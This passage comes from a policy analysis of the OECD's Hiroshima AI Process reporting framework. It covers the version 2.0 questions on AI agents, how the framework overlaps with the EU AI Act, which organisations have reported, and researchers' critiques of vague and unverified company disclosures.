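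Version 1 did not mention agents. In version 2.0 the OECD asks whether organisations develop or deploy them and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what it does. Organisations can answer "not currently implemented", which lets them admit a gap without having to justify it. Other questions cover the risks when several agents interact, and whether users learn that an agent is sending messages or buying things on their behalf. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the first 31 organisations to report under version 2.0 build or deploy agents.

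The OECD also added two items to the framework from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises. They cover testing systems in under-represented languages and publishing statistics on how people use AI. Neither is among the Code's 11 actions, so the framework now covers more than the Code it was built to monitor.

In version 1, the OECD asked about "harmful bias", "disinformation" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It dropped all three terms from the version 2.0 questions and used "fairness", "information integrity" and "societal or public benefits" instead. The OECD did not mention this change in its launch announcements. The new terms partly overlap in meaning with the old ones but are vaguer, and disinformation was the only risk that every G7 member had named in 2023.

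### Did the rules change too?

The published rules barely changed. In June 2026 the OECD's site for the 2.0 pilot still had the attestation, the three checks, the statement that staff would not verify substance and the four grounds for delisting. One small difference is that the downloadable copy of the version 2.0 questionnaire no longer ends with a box confirming accuracy, as the version 1 copy did.

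The OECD changed the disclaimer beside the reports. In March 2026 it told organisations that they were responsible for the accuracy of their reports and should leave out confidential data. By late November it told them that they were "solely responsible", that they needed internal authorisation for whatever they disclosed, and that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them.

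Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with a promise to check that no answers are missing and all links work. Perhaps staff make those checks after publication, or consider them clerical work rather than a review of content. Either way, the OECD now says more emphatically that it does not vouch for anything in the reports.

### Overlap with EU law

Many of the companies that report also sell AI in the EU, where the AI Act imposes legal duties on them. Providers of general-purpose models can use an EU code of practice or other means to show that they meet the Act's requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Their duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them by demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls.

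In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the Act and the code of practice. *Bridging frameworks*, a post by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter on the OECD's blog, reports that 80% of the questions concern something the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those have "strong or partial alignment" with the EU requirement.

The second figure is a share of the first, so about 46% of all the questions align at least partly with EU requirements. The figures combine strong and partial matches, and deciding what counted as partial required judgment. Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company that has already gathered evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report, and the figures support this limited practical conclusion.

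Completing an OECD report does not show that an organisation complies with the law, even where the two cover the same subject. An organisation can report that it publishes no documentation on its systems' limitations, and its report will still be complete. If EU law requires that documentation, that answer would be an admission of breaking the law. The European Commission can ask for proof and inspect the model, whereas the OECD has promised not to verify the answers. The OECD states in its disclaimer that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

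Anyone can read the Hiroshima reports, which is one advantage over the EU system, where much of what a company prepares goes to regulators. Customers and researchers outside government may therefore find an unverified Hiroshima report more useful than a verified EU one they never see.

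## Which companies have reported, and what do their reports show?

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 Hiroshima reports from 44 organisations. It posted 25 of them during 2025, under version 1 of the framework. It posted 31 version 2.0 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November.

| Country | 2025 (25 reports) | 2 October 2026 (31 reports) | November 2026 (4 reports) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
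| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake | Anthropic, Felaris Global, Google (probably), Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | SUHUL |
| Japan | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank | Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie | Cognisant |
| Canada | TELUS, TELUS Digital | Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS | – |
| France | – | Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion | Odysai |
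| Other | ai21, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston, Infosys, KYP.ai, MGOIT, Milestone | Criteo, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston, Infosys, MGOIT | By My Side Labs |

Google probably reported in both rounds, but one US entry in each round has no name in the text of the OECD's list. The 2025 entry is Google's, since Bogen and colleagues include Google's 28-page report in their table of submissions. The 2026 entry is very likely Google's too, though the list alone doesn't confirm it.

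Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and most likely Google have reported in both rounds. Amazon reported only in 2025, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, joined in 2026. Most of the others do not build frontier models. The Japanese organisations are mostly telecoms and electronics companies, RATP runs public transport in Paris, and Fayston is a South Korean school. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the reporting framework the first international one for voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI, and says "at least 20 developers" have reported. "Developers" is a loose description, because the first 20 organisations included the school and a consultancy.

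No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Organisations from Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, submitted nine of the 25 reports in 2025. Participation seems to depend heavily on which governments are recruiting, and French numbers may drop once France's presidency ends.

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again, counting Google. The nine that did not were ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. By the end of November 2026, each of their reports was more than a year old, past the limit for staying on the HAIP Brand list.

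### Pledges and absences

At the launch in May, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report under version 2.0. Only about 20 of them had a report on the OECD's list by 30 November. Those missing included Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini, Sopra Steria, Zalando and the French model developer Mistral AI. Amazon and SoftBank had reported in 2025. Mistral AI has never reported, although it sat on the task force that advised the OECD on the original questionnaire.

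Some of these reports may still be filed. The OECD first encouraged organisations to file by 1 September, but said in November that its next analytical report would draw on everything filed by 15 January 2027. Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, by contrast, reported without having pledged to.

Meta and xAI have never appeared on the list, though both are American companies and therefore eligible to report. Meta was also on the task force. No Chinese developer has reported either, but the OECD's eligibility rules are enough to explain that. China is not a member of the OECD or GPAI and does not adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, so a company based there, such as DeepSeek, cannot take part.

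### What companies described in 2025

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses the first 20 reports. It compares what the organisations wrote under the framework's seven themes but does not test whether their statements were true.

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the main findings, reports that larger technology firms paid more attention than smaller ones to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Common security measures included secure test environments, gradual release, penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and real-time monitoring.

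Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents describing their models and systems. Those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed this information in contracts, where the public can't read it. Many organisations worked with universities and governments, but fewer worked with civil society groups.

Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks, cryptographic signatures or similar tools for establishing content provenance, and those trying them out were mainly larger firms. The Code had recommended such tools almost two years earlier. Companies had good reason to present themselves favourably, so their admission that they had done little is more credible than most of what they reported.

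Leading developers reported taking steps to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence doesn't establish that they took them. The OECD (2025) went beyond this evidence when it announced, in its press release on the analysis, that the developers were "taking significant steps".

### Why the reports are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues drew on more evidence for their January 2026 review. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, interviewed people who had designed or might use the framework, and ran a survey that received 110 responses. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. The team recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey used a convenience sample and its percentages can't be generalized to the whole AI field. About half the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail,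 and awareness is probably lower outside the networks where the team recruited.

The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60. OpenAI's had 30 pages and Anthropic's 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, another ten covered both these and particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest took mixed or other approaches. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

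The reports make it hard to compare how thoroughly two companies test their models, because one report may describe a single model and the other a company-wide policy. About a third of the organisations also relied heavily on links to other pages. Those pages can change after publication, which makes it hard to establish later what a company was disclosing in 2025.

The lack of detail is a bigger problem than the differences in format. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures showing how well these worked. Most did not clearly separate measures already in place from pilots and plans, so a count of practices across the reports would include some that were only intended. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many of its questions were about whether an organisation did something rather than exactly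 what it did.

They also found that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave the least specific answers. Some developers of foundation models wrote at length about their governance but were vague about how it worked in practice. Others gave short answers and pointed to their own published policies. A linked technical document may contain test results that would not fit in a questionnaire, but the company chooses which documents to publish, and the reader has to find the relevant passage.

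The telecoms and IT services companies methodically described the ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews they had extended to AI, but said little about the risks of frontier models. Some small firms mixed useful detail with advertising for their own compliance expertise.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, give Brookings unrestricted donations. Joshua Meltzer, who co-wrote the Brookings review, had left for a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The review states that donations did not influence its findings, and its criticism of large developers is some evidence of that. But its recommendations are mild. It favours better guidance and more disclosure about outside audits, and does not call for inspections.

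### What companies gain from reporting

Participants in the first round often answered such criticism by pointing to what happened inside their companies. The best account of this is *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025). In April and May 2025, the researchers interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the people who had drafted the answers. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers spent 30 to 45 minutes with each company and promised anonymity.

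Many interviewees said that preparing a report had made departments talk to one another and agree on who was responsible for what. But several Japanese companies struggled to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed, while some other companies mostly rearranged information they had already published.

Companies also wrote for different readers, some for the G7 and the OECD, some for national regulators, and others for business customers, the general public or their own staff. This explains much of the variation Bogen and colleagues found, since a report for a customer's engineers will not look like one for shareholders or students looking for jobs.

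The OECD's analysis also found that reporting had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications repeats this in *Reporting Framework*, citing the OECD. The three findings aren't independent, because the same small group of participants supplied most of the evidence, and people who have spent weeks on a report tend to think the work worthwhile. Ema and colleagues couldn't interview eight organisations, including Anthropic and most of the smallest participants, so any different views they held are missing from the interviews.

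The claim of better coordination is still believable, because a company has to consult several departments to fill in a form about security, data and governance. But interviews about coordination can't establish that the company's AI systems became safer.

There is less evidence for peer learning. The OECD describes the reports as a way for companies to compare their practices with their peers', and some of the Tokyo interviewees had read other companies' reports. They noticed how widely the level of detail varied, and some suggested a word or page limit.

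### Should anyone rank the reports?

In June 2025, Ema and colleagues held a meeting at the University of Tokyo with government officials, academics and most of their interviewees. Some participants objected strongly to the evaluation criteria and sample ranking presented there. The OECD has since recorded the same objection, on the grounds that rankings could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

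Ema and colleagues came to share the concern. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. If a rating agency gave points for each safety practice mentioned, companies would mention more practices. They wanted the framework to keep giving companies credit for being open, and suggested that audits might be better handled outside it.

Bogen and colleagues argued that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders can't distinguish it from its competitors, and that companies with weaker practices may resist comparison because it would reveal the difference. In a guest post for the OECD, *HAIP transforming transparency from AI compliance burden to competitive advantage*, Salesforce promoted reporting as a source of "competitive advantage". Reporting seems unlikely to provide one unless customers compare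 the reports.

The participants have a good case against a single overall score, because it would rate a school, a phone company and OpenAI on the same scale. They have a much weaker case against comparing similar companies on a specific practice, such as whether outside experts test a model before release.

### What version 2.0 has improved

The role-based questions and tick boxes in version 2.0 deal with the most practical complaints.

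According to the OECD's post of 1 December, 26 organisations in the first batch of version 2.0 reports use AI agents, for purposes such as customer service, legal research and health care. Twenty of them reported specific ways of identifying the risks that agents bring, and 16 described how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's lifetime.

Only eight companies described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. A model that is harmless in a chat window can do real damage once it has access to a company's email or payments. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees and checks what each AI tool could do without human action, so a lack of resources is a weak excuse for the others.

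Six organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying these risks. Some of them may have one but not have described it, and some of the 20 may have described a practice they seldom follow. The figures also don't show whether practice has improved since 2025, because version 1 had no questions about agents.

### What remains missing

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, consider version 2.0 an improvement on the original. Their main criticism is that the OECD does not ask organisations which AI risks they face or which safeguards address each risk. A company could describe its whole risk management process without naming any specific risk.

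That criticism is perhaps a little harsh, since some tick boxes refer to specific risks and one question invites organisations to describe situations where their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But the form doesn't require companies to list their risks with the safeguards for each, and without such a list a reader can't tell whether a company has dealt with its most serious risks or only the easiest ones.

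The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had evidence that companies leave such things out when they can. They examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 32 did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk, and 71 reported some safeguards but rarely linked them to a particular risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

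The Commonwealth Bank of Australia supported the study and reviewed its design, and some companies in the sample help to fund the research group. According to the paper, none of these organisations influenced the results. A more important limit here is that the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which report to the OECD but were not listed companies. The study shows what large companies tend to omit from documents they design themselves, but only suggests what they might omit from a Hiroshima report.

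The reports also remain unverified, and they do not include the question on outside audits that Bogen and colleagues had wanted. The OECD has not fully acted on their simpler request to let readers filter reports by an organisation's size and role. The website lets readers search by keyword, country and reporting period.

Incentives to report are also still weak. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the OECD's task force reported in the first round, even though they knew the framework well. OpenText, another member, has since reported. Bogen and colleagues suggested that governments and large corporate customers should count a good report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts. One of the Tokyo interviewees thought that interest from shareholders and institutional investors could strongly encourage companies to report. Either would give companies a commercial reason to report,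 but also a stronger reason to exaggerate, so the lack of verification would matter more.
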